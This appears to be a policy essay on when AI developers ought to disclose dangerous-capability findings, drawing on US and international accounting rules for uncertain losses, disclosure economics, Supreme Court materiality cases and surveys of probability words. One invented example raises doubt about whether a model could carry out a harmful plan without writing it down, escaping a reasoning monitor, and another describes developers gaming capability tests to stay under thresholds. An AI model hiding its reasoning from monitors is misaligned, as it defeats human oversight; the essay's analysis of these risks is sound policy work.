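# Probability thresholds for disclosing AI risks, and what accounting for uncertain losses teaches about them

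## Uncertain losses in accounting and risk claims in AI

A disclosure threshold is the level of likelihood, severity or both at which someone who knows about a danger has to describe it to other people. Financial accounting in the United States has had one for uncertain losses since 1975. Companies record likely losses in their accounts, describe less likely ones in the notes, and may generally leave out unlikely ones. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems now face a similar question about how likely a harm has to be before they must tell anyone. Their own tests sometimes suggest that a model could help someone cause severe harm, and their arguments for a model's safety sometimes have gaps. Accountants have dealt with this question for decades, at least for losses of a company's own money.

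### One lawsuit under the American rule

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies, explains its rule on uncertain losses with an invented lawsuit. A company's trial is still under way when its financial year ends. If the company loses, it expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million, and no amount in that range seems a better estimate than any other. *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook from the accounting firm KPMG, reprints the example alongside the current text of the rule.

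Accountants call this a loss contingency, which is an existing situation that may turn out to have caused a loss, depending on future events. In the lawsuit, the company has already done whatever provoked the suit, and only the verdict is missing. A company with an uninsured warehouse also runs a risk, but it has no loss to account for until the warehouse burns. Jorgensen and Mano's *FASB Statement No. 5* recounts that before 1975, companies without insurance could record a charge for such risks anyway. The new rule ended this practice.

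That rule was Statement of Financial Accounting Standards No. 5, or FAS 5, which is now ASC 450-20 in the FASB's rulebook. *AU Section 337B* (1975), an exhibit from the PCAOB, the US regulator of auditors, reproduces the original wording, and the definitions of the three tiers are the same today. A loss is probable when the future events that would confirm it "are likely to occur", remote when the chance is "slight", and reasonably possible when the chance is "more than remote but less than likely".

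There is not a percentage in sight, and the middle definition has no content of its own, since it covers whatever the other two leave over. Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* confirms that the definitions contain "no quantitative thresholds" and that companies have to use judgment. (KPMG ventures that in practice "remote" means 10% or less, though people turn these words into numbers in very different ways.)

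Suppose the company's lawyers think it will probably lose. A company must recognize a loss, which means recording it in the accounts as a liability and an expense, if the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The invented lawsuit meets both conditions, because a range counts as an estimate. Because no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, the company records the minimum, $3 million, and discloses in the notes that it could lose up to $6 million more. If $4 million were the best estimate, it would record $4 million and disclose a further exposure of up to $5 million. Recognition lowers the reported profit but doesn't set any cash aside.

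The estimability test is meant to keep amounts "so uncertain as to impair the integrity of those statements" out of financial statements. KPMG reports that companies rarely avoid recognizing a probable loss on this ground, and that it would not expect a company to keep claiming it cannot estimate a loss that stays probable over several periods. A company that cannot estimate a probable loss must still describe it in the notes and state that it has no estimate. This disclosure requirement is relevant to dangers whose potential losses nobody knows how to estimate.

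If the lawyers instead think that losing is reasonably possible but not probable, the company records no loss and its profit is unchanged. It must still disclose the risk in the notes to its accounts. The notes must explain what the lawsuit is about and give the possible loss or range of loss, or state that the company cannot estimate it. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, have complained for years about companies that withhold the range because they cannot estimate it with "precision" or "confidence", although KPMG points out that the rule uses neither word.

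If a company's lawyers think the chance of losing a lawsuit is remote, the company generally doesn't have to disclose it. The US government's accounts follow the same framework. *Accounting for Liabilities of the Federal Government* (1998), from FASAB, the board that sets accounting rules for federal agencies, gives three options for a possible loss, which can be reported on the balance sheet, reported in the footnotes, or "not mentioned".

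Accounting rules classify uncertain losses by likelihood first and consider size later. A 5% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $50 million, yet under KPMG's reading of "remote" the company need not disclose it, while a likely loss of $3 million is recorded in the accounts. The FASB noticed this problem and in 2010 proposed requiring disclosure of some remote but severe losses, but it dropped the plan in 2012.

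The rule also has an exception for claims that nobody has made yet. FAS 5 gives the example of a company that thinks it may have infringed a patent, but whose owner does not seem to have noticed. The company must disclose the possible loss only if the owner will probably bring a claim and a bad outcome is at least reasonably possible. If a claim is not probable, the company need not disclose anything, however badly the case might go in court. The bar for disclosure is therefore higher when only the company knows about the problem. A developer with test results on an unreleased AI model is often in that position.

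### How a real case moved through the tiers

The drug company Mylan sold the EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions. It classified the EpiPen as a generic drug for Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme, and so paid the government much smaller rebates than it would have owed on a branded drug. In October 2014 the agency that runs Medicaid told Mylan that the classification was wrong, and in November the Department of Justice subpoenaed the company. Mylan first told investors about the investigation on 7 October 2016, when it announced a $465 million settlement.

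In its complaint against Mylan, the SEC (2019) alleged that a loss was reasonably possible by the time Mylan filed its report for the third quarter of 2015. By then, the Justice Department had refused to close the case and had asked Mylan to sign an agreement that paused the statute of limitations. Mylan had also produced an analysis that put the potential damages for a single quarter at roughly $12 million to $42 million. The SEC alleged that by the next summer the loss was probable and Mylan could estimate it. Mylan's own figures for 2015 alone ranged from about $114 million to $260 million. In July 2016 the Justice Department said it was ready to sue, and Mylan offered $50 million to settle. The report that Mylan filed on 9 August 2016 neither disclosed the possible loss nor recorded an expense for it.

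The SEC never put a percentage on Mylan's chance of a loss. It inferred the tier from a refusal to drop the case, a damages calculation and a settlement offer. This suggests that a regulator can enforce tiers defined only in words if there is a record of such events. The case is weaker evidence for this than a court judgment would be, because Mylan settled and accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Mylan to Pay $30 Million for Disclosure and Accounting Failure* (2019).

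The SEC also objected in its complaint that Mylan had described a past event as only a possibility. Mylan's annual reports for 2014 and 2015 warned that a governmental authority "may take a position contrary" to Mylan's own, but the Medicaid agency had already done so.

### The international rule, and why gains wait longer

Companies that report under international standards follow the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), which dates from 1998. It also has a tier for "probable" losses, but defines the word as "more likely than not", so the threshold is just above 50%. KPMG places the American "probable" higher, at roughly what international standards call "highly probable". If the lawyers in the invented lawsuit gave the company a 60% chance of losing, the company would have to record the loss under the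 international rule, but might well have to disclose it only in a note under the American rule.

IAS 37 requires companies to disclose a possible loss that falls short of the threshold for recognition, unless the chance of having to pay is remote, and it gives no number for "remote" either. The IFRS Foundation's short summary of the standard, *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (2025), uses litigation as its example of an item that belongs in the notes.

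Two details of IAS 37 matter for what follows. First, companies must assess similar obligations together as a class. A manufacturer that has sold 10,000 kettles under warranty can be fairly sure that some will cost it money, even though any given kettle probably won't. Because the kettles are assessed together, the loss is probable. Second, in "extremely rare cases" where disclosure would seriously prejudice a company's position in a dispute, the company may withhold the details. It must still describe the general nature of the dispute and state that it has withheld information and why.

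Accounting rules treat gains more strictly than losses. In the invented lawsuit, the opponent would receive whatever the company pays, so its gain is exactly as probable as the company's loss. Under American rules, the opponent still records nothing until the gain is realised, which typically means it has the cash or a claim to it. Under IAS 37, the opponent mentions the gain in the notes once it is probable and records it once it is virtually certain.

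| | US rule (ASC 450) | International rule (IAS 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Company records a loss | Likely to occur, and reasonably estimable | More likely than not, and reliably estimable |
| Company only discloses a loss | Reasonably possible, or probable with no estimate | Less likely than that but not remote, or no reliable estimate |
| Company may keep quiet about a loss | Remote | Remote |
| Company records a gain | When realised | When virtually certain |

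The stated reason is that early recognition could put income in the accounts "that may never be realised". IAS 37 also requires caution under uncertainty so that companies do not overstate income or understate liabilities, though it forbids deliberately overstating liabilities. Another reason is that companies already have an incentive to announce good news, so few need a rule to make them do it.

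### Materiality

Accounting rules require companies to disclose uncertain losses only if they are material, meaning that information about them could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the people who rely on it. Deloitte's *Disclosure Considerations* quotes the SEC staff's version of the test, which is whether an additional loss would be "material to a decision to buy or sell" the company's securities. A loss of $3 million could bankrupt a small firm but would matter little to Mylan, where the EpiPen alone brought in about $1 billion a year. The possible bill for the EpiPen mattered more. Mylan's share price fell 4.7% on 2 September 2016, after news outlets reported that members of Congress had accused the company of underpaying the government.

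Companies cannot avoid the tiers by saying that a case is "not expected to be material". The SEC staff reject that statement if a further loss is reasonably possible and would be large enough to matter to an investor.

American companies face a likelihood threshold written in words, but the severity threshold is sometimes a dollar amount. A separate SEC rule, Item 103, requires companies to report material legal proceedings. For environmental cases brought by a government, it sets the threshold at $300,000 in expected sanctions, raised from $100,000 in 2020. A company may choose a higher threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is less. Item 103 has no likelihood tiers, so a company must report a material pending case even if it is confident of winning.

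### What AI developers know about their models

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. If someone sues a frontier developer, ASC 450 applies as it would to any other company. The link to securities law is also becoming closer. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC, which is the document a company submits before selling shares to the public. But ASC 450 deals with losses to the company itself, so harm that a model might do to other people enters the accounts only if the company is likely to have to pay for it.

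In dangerous-capability tests, developers give a model tasks that would matter to someone planning an attack, such as breaking into a computer network or solving the practical problems of making a biological weapon, and see how far it gets. A dangerous-capability finding is a result suggesting that the model could materially help cause severe harm. The developer's response depends on its safety framework, its published policy for assessing and managing severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters that block certain requests.

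A developer may justify using or releasing a model by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. When it releases the model, it usually publishes a system card that describes the model, the tests and some of the results.

Two invented examples show the kinds of claim at issue. The first is a capability finding. A developer asks forty biology students to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure, half using its model and half using an ordinary search engine, and the plans made with the model contain far fewer serious mistakes. The second is a doubt about a safety case. A developer wants to let a model write code inside the company. The developer's safety case relies on a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning before the model acts, but the developer admits that it does not know whether the model could carry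 out a harmful plan without writing the plan down.

The students' results closely resemble a loss contingency. The ability already exists, but whether it does any damage depends on whether somebody later tries to misuse the model, gets past the safeguards and succeeds. The doubt about the monitor is harder to classify, because nothing has gone wrong and the uncertainty is about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. FAS 5 covers a similar problem, in which a lawyer cannot say that the client will win. As the PCAOB excerpts show, the lawyer's silence does not necessarily make the loss probable under the rule. The company still has to judge the odds, and it must disclose a loss in the notes if the loss is only reasonably possible. By analogy, a developer that cannot vouch for its monitor has not shown that the model is dangerous, but it also has no basis for calling the danger remote.

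### Four questions for a disclosure rule

A rule on when developers must disclose AI risks has to specify how likely the harm must be and what that likelihood refers to. The chance that any particular user turns a model into a weapon is tiny, but the chance that someone among many millions of users does so may not be. The accounting for kettle warranties, which considers all the kettles sold together, suggests using the chance across all users.

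ASC 450 is a poor guide to the separate question of how severe a harm must be to require disclosure, since it lets companies omit remote losses of almost any size. Materiality alone is not enough either, because it measures severity by what would change an investor's mind, and most of the people a dangerous model might hurt are not investors.

Who receives the disclosure also matters. The Justice Department knew a great deal about Mylan's exposure because Mylan had sent it the figures, while shareholders knew nothing. The SEC alleged that even some of the finance staff responsible for assessing the loss had not heard about important developments in the case. Public disclosure carries an added risk with AI, because a detailed account of a dangerous ability can help the people most eager to use it. A regulator could receive details that the public does not.

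The last question is how soon to disclose a risk. In accounting, a company must reassess its uncertain losses each time it reports. According to the SEC, Mylan let four reports go by. An AI model can go from its first worrying test result to general release between one quarterly report and the next.

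## What theory predicts about disclosure thresholds

A disclosure rule would be unnecessary if companies volunteered everything they knew, and economists have a well-known argument that companies have an incentive to do so. If buyers assume that a seller who withholds information is hiding something bad, any seller whose news is better than buyers assume gains by sharing it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists now call the result unravelling.

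### How silence unravels

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates unravelling with students who choose whether to reveal their grade averages. The averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and nobody can lie about theirs. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal their averages. The others average 2.9, so an employer treats every silent student as a 2.9. Silent students above 2.9 now lose by keeping quiet. Once they reveal their averages, the remaining silent students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing it.

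If the same logic held for AI, the developer of a fairly safe model would publish its test results so that nobody mistook the model for a worse one. The developer of the next safest model would then do the same, and so on, until a regulator could see every developer's results without requiring disclosure.

The argument holds only if disclosure is free and verifiable, readers know that the company has the information, and readers and the company agree about what counts as good news. The last condition is doubtful for AI. A test result that shows a model to be dangerous also shows it to be capable, so investors may welcome a result that would worry a regulator.

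### Costs and excuses

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed how a cost of disclosure changes what people reveal. A student now reveals a grade only if doing so improves the employer's opinion by more than the cost. Smith defines the cut-off as the grade T at which T − c equals the average of all grades below T, where c is the cost. If grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, the cut-off is T = 2 + 2c. At a cost of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 keeps quiet and employers treat them all as having 2.3. A student with exactly 2.6 ends up with 2.3 whether or not they reveal it. At a cost of 0.6, the cut-off rises to 3.2 and most students keep quiet, and at a cost of 1 or more nobody reveals anything.

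Ronald Dye found a different explanation in 1985, which holds even if disclosure is free. Suppose one student in five has not received a grade yet and cannot prove it. An employer who meets a silent student cannot assume the grade is poor, because the student may not have one. Students with poor grades can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for those without grades. In the grades example, everyone with a grade below about 2.62 stays silent. If half the students have no grade, the cut-off rises to about 2.83.

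When an AI developer says nothing about biological weapons, outsiders can't tell whether it found a problem or never tested for one. A rule could remove this ambiguity by requiring developers to disclose which tests they have run. A duty to disclose findings without a duty to test would give developers a reason not to test, because they would then have no findings to disclose.

Smith thinks costs better explain silence when a company obviously has the information, as when it redacts a contract it must file with the SEC. Dye's explanation suits drug trials, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive. Neither theory explains well why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that such models cannot explain how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue if the news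 comes out late. So voluntary disclosure can bring out some bad news, but a regulator can't infer much from silence.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

Verrecchia's model gives every company the same cost of disclosure. A leading AI lab probably has more to lose from disclosing than a lagging one, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this difference. In the model, a lab finds verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders use the warning to patch vulnerable software or tighten access. A rival lab also reads it and takes it as a clue that the first lab has made progress, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects. The rival may then bring forward its next training run, which makes an accident more likely. Advanced labs lose more when a rival tries to catch up, so they withhold warnings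 more often.

In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of other labs with one. The rival speeds up after 61% of the warnings. On balance, the warnings still lower the chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points from a baseline of 3.6%. A larger reward for publishing raises the two shares to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident is about 0.08 percentage points higher than if nobody could publish a warning. About 60% of published warnings come from advanced labs in both cases, so someone looking only at those warnings would hardly notice the change.

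In the model, labs without outside rewards don't publish warnings that would backfire, because they gain from a warning only if it makes an accident less likely.

If every lab had to publish its dangerous findings, the rival would know that advanced labs were no longer withholding theirs, and it would speed up after every warning. With the same numbers, this mandate raises the chance of an accident from 3.6% to 3.8%. Requiring every lab to send its findings to defenders confidentially lowers the chance to 3.2%, even if a confidential warning does only two-thirds as much good as a public one. Ding also considers a voluntary confidential channel alongside public warnings. This cuts the rival's response to a public warning from 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

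These numbers are illustrative, and the confidential reports in the model never leak. The model also assumes that warnings reveal nothing directly about how good the lab's system is, which is rarely true in practice. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, it also published benchmark results. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The model is more useful for explaining why a public mandate and a confidential one could have opposite effects than for predicting how large either effect would be.

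### A trigger from costs and benefits

Suppose a harm will occur with probability p if nobody acts, and a timely warning would avert an amount B of that harm. Disclosure costs C whether or not the harm would have happened. The expected benefit of disclosure is p × B, so disclosure is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C. Dividing both sides by B gives the threshold:

p* = C / B

If a disclosure costs $1 million and the warning would avert $20 million of harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the warning would avert $1 billion, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. A risk with a 2% chance of happening should therefore go into the report only in the second case.

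A threshold as low as 0.1% produces many false alarms. Of 1,000 disclosures of risks with exactly that probability, about 999 will concern harms that would never have happened. The 1,000 disclosures together cost $1 billion, and the one that concerns a real harm averts $1 billion in losses, so disclosure breaks even at the threshold and produces a net gain above it. This calculation treats each disclosure separately, so it leaves out the possibility that readers take serious risks less seriously when they are listed among minor ones.

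By the same formula, KPMG's 10% line for "remote" is right only for risks where a warning would avert ten times what it costs. A 10% threshold may be about right for a lawsuit over a few million dollars, but it is a hundred times too high for a harm a thousand times larger than the cost of disclosure.

Without a mandate, a company would use a different threshold, because it pays for the disclosure but suffers only part of the harm. If it would bear 1% of the $1 billion loss, it stands to lose $10 million, and it would volunteer a warning only when the chance of harm is above 10%, compared with the 0.1% threshold that is right for everyone else. In the $20 million case, it would lose $200,000, which is less than the cost of the disclosure, so it would say nothing even if the harm were certain. This gap between thresholds is the main economic argument for a mandate, and it can exist even when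 the company is honest.

B is only the harm that a warning would avert, not the full harm from the disaster. If a disaster would cost $1 billion but a warning could prevent just 2% of the damage, B is $20 million and the threshold goes back up to 5%. B also depends on who receives the warning, since a regulator who can delay a release may avert more harm than a member of the public who cannot.

C also depends on who receives the disclosure, since publication can help attackers and may set off the race in Ding's model. Suppose that publishing a finding and reporting it confidentially would each avert $1 billion of harm. If the side effects cost $50 million for publication and $1 million for the report, the thresholds are 5% and 0.1%. The finding could then require a report to a regulator at a much lower probability than it would require a public statement.

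Nobody can estimate p precisely for a rare AI disaster, but applying the formula often doesn't require a precise estimate. If the threshold is 0.1% and a developer's experts put p anywhere between 1% and 20%, the developer has to disclose. The decision is hard when the experts' range includes the threshold, or when they disagree about B by a factor of a hundred.

### Probability and magnitude in court

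The US Supreme Court adopted a test much like p × B in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic began talks in 1976 with a company that wanted to buy it. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the first denial sued.

Basic argued that merger talks were not material until the two sides had agreed in principle on the deal's price and structure. The Court rejected this test (the opinion is on FindLaw). It accepted that a bright line is easier to follow, but held that treating any single fact as always decisive "must necessarily be overinclusive or underinclusive". Courts would instead weigh the merger's probability against its magnitude for the company. Evidence of probability could include board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations,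 while evidence of magnitude could include the size of the two companies and the likely premium over the share price. The SEC later used the same sort of evidence to reconstruct Mylan's chance of a loss.

NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* describes the test for materiality as probability multiplied by magnitude. The Court spoke only of balancing the two, but under either version a merger can be material even if it will probably not happen. The opinion cites an earlier case in which merger talks were material because the merger, though "still less than probable", would have greatly raised earnings per share.

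The Court's test does not include C, the cost of disclosure. Basic had argued that secrecy protects negotiations, and the Court replied that this has no bearing on whether information matters to an investor. Such costs are relevant to the separate question of whether a company has a duty to speak. The test's magnitude also differs from B, the harm that a warning would avert, because it measures how much an event matters to the company's investors.

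A footnote in the opinion gives a small example of unravelling. If a company truthfully denies merger rumours when there are no talks and says "no comment" when there are, everyone soon learns that "no comment" means talks are under way. The Court didn't tell companies which policy to adopt, and it confirmed that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to disclose.

Twenty-three years later, shareholders sued Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, for not disclosing reports it had received that some users lost their sense of smell. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx*, the company wanted a bright-line rule that such reports matter only if they are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. By this convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

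In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to require statistical significance for reports of harm to be material. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court allows suit against Zicam maker to proceed* (2011), the Court reasoned that doctors and the US drug regulator often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might do so too. The decision let the lawsuit continue but did not settle whether Matrixx had broken the law. It also did not make every complaint material, because the Court required "something more" than the existence of reports. The reports' source, content and context could provide this.

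Tests of AI models are often small, so a significance rule would let developers leave a lot undisclosed. In the earlier example of forty biology students, suppose 6 of the 20 who used the model produced a workable plan, compared with 2 of the 20 who used a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 24% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Under Matrixx's proposed rule, the developer could keep the result to itself. Under p* = C/B, it might well have to disclose the result, because a fair chance that the model really helps attackers is more than the 0.1% threshold requires.

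*Matrixx* is a weaker precedent for mandatory disclosure than it first appears. HBW Insight (2011) quotes the Court as saying that companies "can control what they have to disclose" by controlling what they say to the market. Matrixx faced legal trouble partly because, after learning of a researcher's presentation linking Zicam to loss of smell, it forecast that earnings would rise by 50% and later by 80%. Without such statements, the same reports might not have created a duty to disclose. An AI developer that says little about safety could similarly stay silent unless another law required it to speak.

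### Gaming a cut-off

A bright line also gives companies a target. *Classifications Manipulation and Nash Accounting Standards* (Dye, 2002) studies reports that put a company into one of two classes, when the company prefers one class and can spend effort to get into it. The official standard is what a company must meet to be in the preferred class. The shadow standard is the one companies actually follow once they account for the possibility of manipulation.

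Suppose developers must disclose any AI model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer gains 10 units of profit if its model scores 50 or below, and lowering the score costs it 2 units per point. It might lower the score by giving the model less time, fewer attempts or worse tools during the test.

| True score | Cost of reporting 50 | Gain from avoiding disclosure | What the developer does |
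|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 10 | Reports honestly, no disclosure |
| 53 | 6 | 10 | Games the test, no disclosure |
| 55 | 10 | 10 | Breaks even |
| 58 | 16 | 10 | Reports honestly and discloses |

The official standard is 50 and the shadow standard is 55. In general, the shadow standard equals the official one plus the value of avoiding disclosure (here 10) divided by the cost of lowering the reported score by one point (here 2). A well-informed reader who sees a reported score of 50 knows the true score could be as high as 55.

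A rule-maker who wants disclosure from every developer with a true score above 50 can therefore set the official threshold at 45. Developers with true scores between 45 and 50 will manipulate their scores to get under it, but those above 50 will find this too expensive. The rule works as intended even though some developers break it. An honest developer with a score of 48 is worse off, because it has to disclose while a less scrupulous competitor with the same score does not.

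A rule-maker who ignores gaming sets the line at 50 but gets disclosure only from 55 upward. It may also see a cluster of scores at or just below 50 and conclude that most models are safe. The gap between the official and shadow standards widens when staying below the line is worth more. If a new law attaches expensive safeguards to any score above 50, so that staying below is worth 20, the shadow standard rises to 60 while the official one stays at 50. Raising the cost of manipulation narrows the gap. If outside testers make each point cost 5 and the stakes are the original ones, the shadow standard falls to 52. Whether AI developers game their tests in practice is a separate question, best checked against their own reports.

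### Strict lines and the chance of getting caught

The example assumes that each point of manipulation costs the same wherever the line is. But much of the cost comes from the risk of getting caught, which can depend on how strict the rule is. *Accounting Standards, Regulatory Enforcement, and Investment Decisions* (Laux and Stocken, 2013) studies this in a model where a manager looks for new projects and needs a favourable report to raise money for them. The manager may issue a favourable report only if the project's quality, meaning its chance of success, is above the official line. Here the company wants to be above the line, so a stricter line is a higher one.

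If a regulator investigates, its chance of proving a violation is v + (1 − v) × gap, where v measures how easily outsiders can verify the facts and the gap is the distance between the project's true quality and the official line. Suppose v is 0.2 and the manager passes off a project with a 50% chance of success as one that meets the line. The regulator can prove the violation 28% of the time if the line is at 60%, and 36% of the time if it is at 70%, because the same project then falls further below the line. If v is 1, the regulator always proves the violation, so a stricter line doesn't improve its chances.

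When the official standard rises, this deterrent effect raises the shadow standard too, but by less, so managers misreport a wider range of projects. Laux and Stocken therefore warn against judging a rule by how often companies break it. In their model, when facts are hard to verify, the best rule leads to some cheating but also to better decisions than a lax rule that everybody obeys. The best official standard can be stricter than the one the rule-maker wants, because the rule-maker expects companies to fall short of it.

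Stricter rules can also backfire. A manager who expects more penalties has less reason to look for projects, so the company has to offer a bigger bonus for successful ones, which makes the manager more eager to get weak projects approved. When facts are easy to verify, this effect outweighs the deterrent, and a stricter official standard lowers the shadow standard. The rule-maker then does best to set an official standard that nobody has a reason to cheat on, and to tighten it only as penalties rise. When facts are hard to verify, stronger enforcement lets the rule-maker relax the official standard instead.

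A regulator can check an AI model's test score fairly easily if it can rerun the same test on the same model. Checking a developer's estimate that the model has a 3% chance of contributing to a disaster would be much harder. The theory therefore gives a stronger reason to build a safety margin into a probability threshold than into a test-score threshold. The backfiring effect may not carry over to AI, because it depends on managers whose pay rises when a project goes ahead. It would matter most at developers that reward staff for releasing models.

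### Splitting one risk into ten

Developers can also stay below a probability threshold without changing any measurement. Suppose the rule requires disclosure of any risk with a chance above 5%, and a developer lists ten ways its model could cause serious harm, each with a 4% chance. The developer doesn't have to disclose any of them. If the ten harms are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.96 to the tenth power, or about 66%. The chance that at least one happens is therefore about 34%, nearly seven times the threshold.

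A threshold based on p × B has the same weakness. If a warning about any one of the ten risks would avert $20 million in harm and cost $1 million, each warning has an expected benefit of $800,000, which is less than its cost. A single report covering all ten for the same $1 million would have an expected benefit of $8 million. The developer may have split the list without bad intent, because one team tests for cyberattacks, another tests for biological weapons, and each reports on its own area.

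One remedy is to assess the risks together, as IAS 37 requires for the 10,000 kettles. This is easy for kettles because their faults are similar and the manufacturer has years of repair records. It is harder for AI risks because they may share a cause. If all ten depend on whether attackers get past the same filter, they could happen together or not at all, and the chance of at least one happening could be as low as 4%. If no two could happen together, it would be 40%. A rule that combines risks therefore has to specify which ones belong together and require developers to explain how far those risks depend on the same safeguards.

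## Experiments on how people read and use thresholds

Dye's model assumes that everyone knows what the official threshold is. The American accounting rule states its threshold in words, and for more than forty years researchers have asked auditors, managers and lenders what percentages they assign to those words.

### The tier words in percentages

Reimers (1992), in *Additional Evidence on the Need for Disclosure Reform*, asked auditors, engineering managers, marketing managers and business students to turn 30 expressions of uncertainty into numbers. They broadly agreed on what "remote", "reasonably possible" and "probable" meant. The auditors in her study put "remote" at 9.4% on average, according to Doupnik and Richter's *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*. The American accountants in Doupnik and Richter's own survey put it at 16.4%.

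Individual answers vary a lot around these averages. Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1994), in *Between-Auditor Differences in the Interpretation of Probability Phrases*, questioned 49 audit managers, whose average for "remote" was 12.3%. The managers differed substantially in how they read the phrases they used at work, and mostly didn't realise it, so they had little reason to ask a colleague what a phrase meant. The researchers proposed a five-level scale of phrases less prone to this problem: "remote", "low", "as likely as not", "more likely than not" and "highly probable". The scale includes only one of the rule's three tier words, "remote".

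In *Auditors interpretations of `in-isolation' verbal probability expressions*, Shying asked 55 auditors in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore for the lowest probability they associated with each phrase. The average minimum for "remote" ranged from 9% in Hong Kong to 12% in Singapore, and for "reasonably possible" from 55% in Malaysia to 65% in Singapore. The standard deviation for "reasonably possible" in Malaysia was 27 points, so answers of 30% and 80% were both fairly ordinary. In Singapore, the average minimum for "reasonably possible" was higher than the 62% for "probable", even though "probable" is meant to be the higher tier.

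According to Shying, Laswad and Mak surveyed New Zealand's standard setters in 1997 and found that they read "probable" and "more likely than less likely" as different probabilities, although New Zealand's framework defines one as the other. The auditors in Shying's own study set an average minimum of 62% to 63% for "probable" and 54% to 57% for "more likely than not", which is how IAS 37 defines "probable". In *Interpretation of probability expressions by financial directors and auditors of UK companies*, Simon (2002) asked British auditors and the finance directors of large listed companies to interpret 30 expressions. Many of the expressions conveyed their meaning well but several did not, and Simon suggested that standard setters reconsider using those.

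The Australian and Korean accounting standards boards (AASB and KASB) ran a larger survey. Their *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015) gives preliminary results from 661 responses by auditors and people who prepare company accounts. Respondents gave a lower and an upper bound for each term. Capriotti and Waldrup (2005), in *Miscommunication Of Uncertainties In Financial Statements*, asked 81 commercial loan officers at a regional bank for similar ranges. The table gives Reimers's ranges as Capriotti and Waldrup rounded them, to the nearest ten.

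| Study | Who answered | "Remote" | "Reasonably possible" | "Probable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reimers | Auditors | 10–20% | 50–70% | 70–90% |
| Capriotti and Waldrup | 81 loan officers | 5–17% | 50–69% | 66–85% |
| AASB and KASB | 77 Australian auditors | 3–13% | 47–71% | 60–87% |
| Shying | 55 Asian auditors (average minimums by country) | 9–12% | 55–65% | 62–63% |

Translation can change a threshold substantially. Korea's version of the international standards uses two different expressions for "remote", one in the rule on disclosing liabilities and the other in a rule on recognising assets. Korean respondents put the first at 26.8% on average and the second at 9.9%. The Australians, who read the same English word in both rules, gave 11.3% and 9.1%. Context alone made little difference to the Australians, so most of the Korean gap probably comes from the wording. A Korean company could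 therefore leave out a 20% risk that an Australian company would disclose under the same international standard.

In *Context‐Dependence of Auditors' Interpretations of the SFAS No. 5 Probability Expressions*, Amer, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) found that audit managers attached a higher percentage to "probable" when the event was more common. If this carried over to AI, "probable" would mean a lower percentage for a rare disaster than for a routine software fault. Evidence on the effect of the loss's size is mixed. According to Doupnik and Richter, Schultz and Reckers found in 1981 that it affected how auditors read the tier words, while Jiambalvo and Wilner found in 1985 that it didn't affect decisions about disclosure. Schultz and Reckers also found that auditors' answers varied less after they had discussed the case in a group.

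Writers and readers of accounts may also attach different probabilities to the same word. Aharony and Dotan (2004), in *A Comparative Analysis of Auditor, Manager and Financial Analyst Interpretations*, found that managers and auditors gave very similar numbers for "remote" and "probable", but that financial analysts read both words more conservatively. A company and its auditor can therefore agree on a tier and still mislead readers.

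People are more consistent when they start with a number. Du and Stevens (2011), in *Numeric‐to‐verbal translation of probability expressions in SFAS 5*, asked accounting students to choose a tier word for each of 11 probabilities. The students' choices showed clear thresholds and didn't depend on how common the event was. Du and Stevens recommend that auditors estimate a percentage first and then choose the word that matches it. Experienced auditors might behave differently from students, but the advice would be easy to build into a rule for AI developers.

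### A gap between adjoining tiers

Under the rule, "reasonably possible" starts where "remote" ends, but most readers leave a gap between the two terms. If a company has a 25% chance of losing a lawsuit, the loss is reasonably possible by the rule's definition, and the company must disclose it. An auditor who went by the Australian averages would find 25% too high for "remote", which ends at about 13%, and too low for "reasonably possible", which starts at about 47%. A company that didn't want to disclose the lawsuit could sincerely say that it did not consider a loss reasonably possible.

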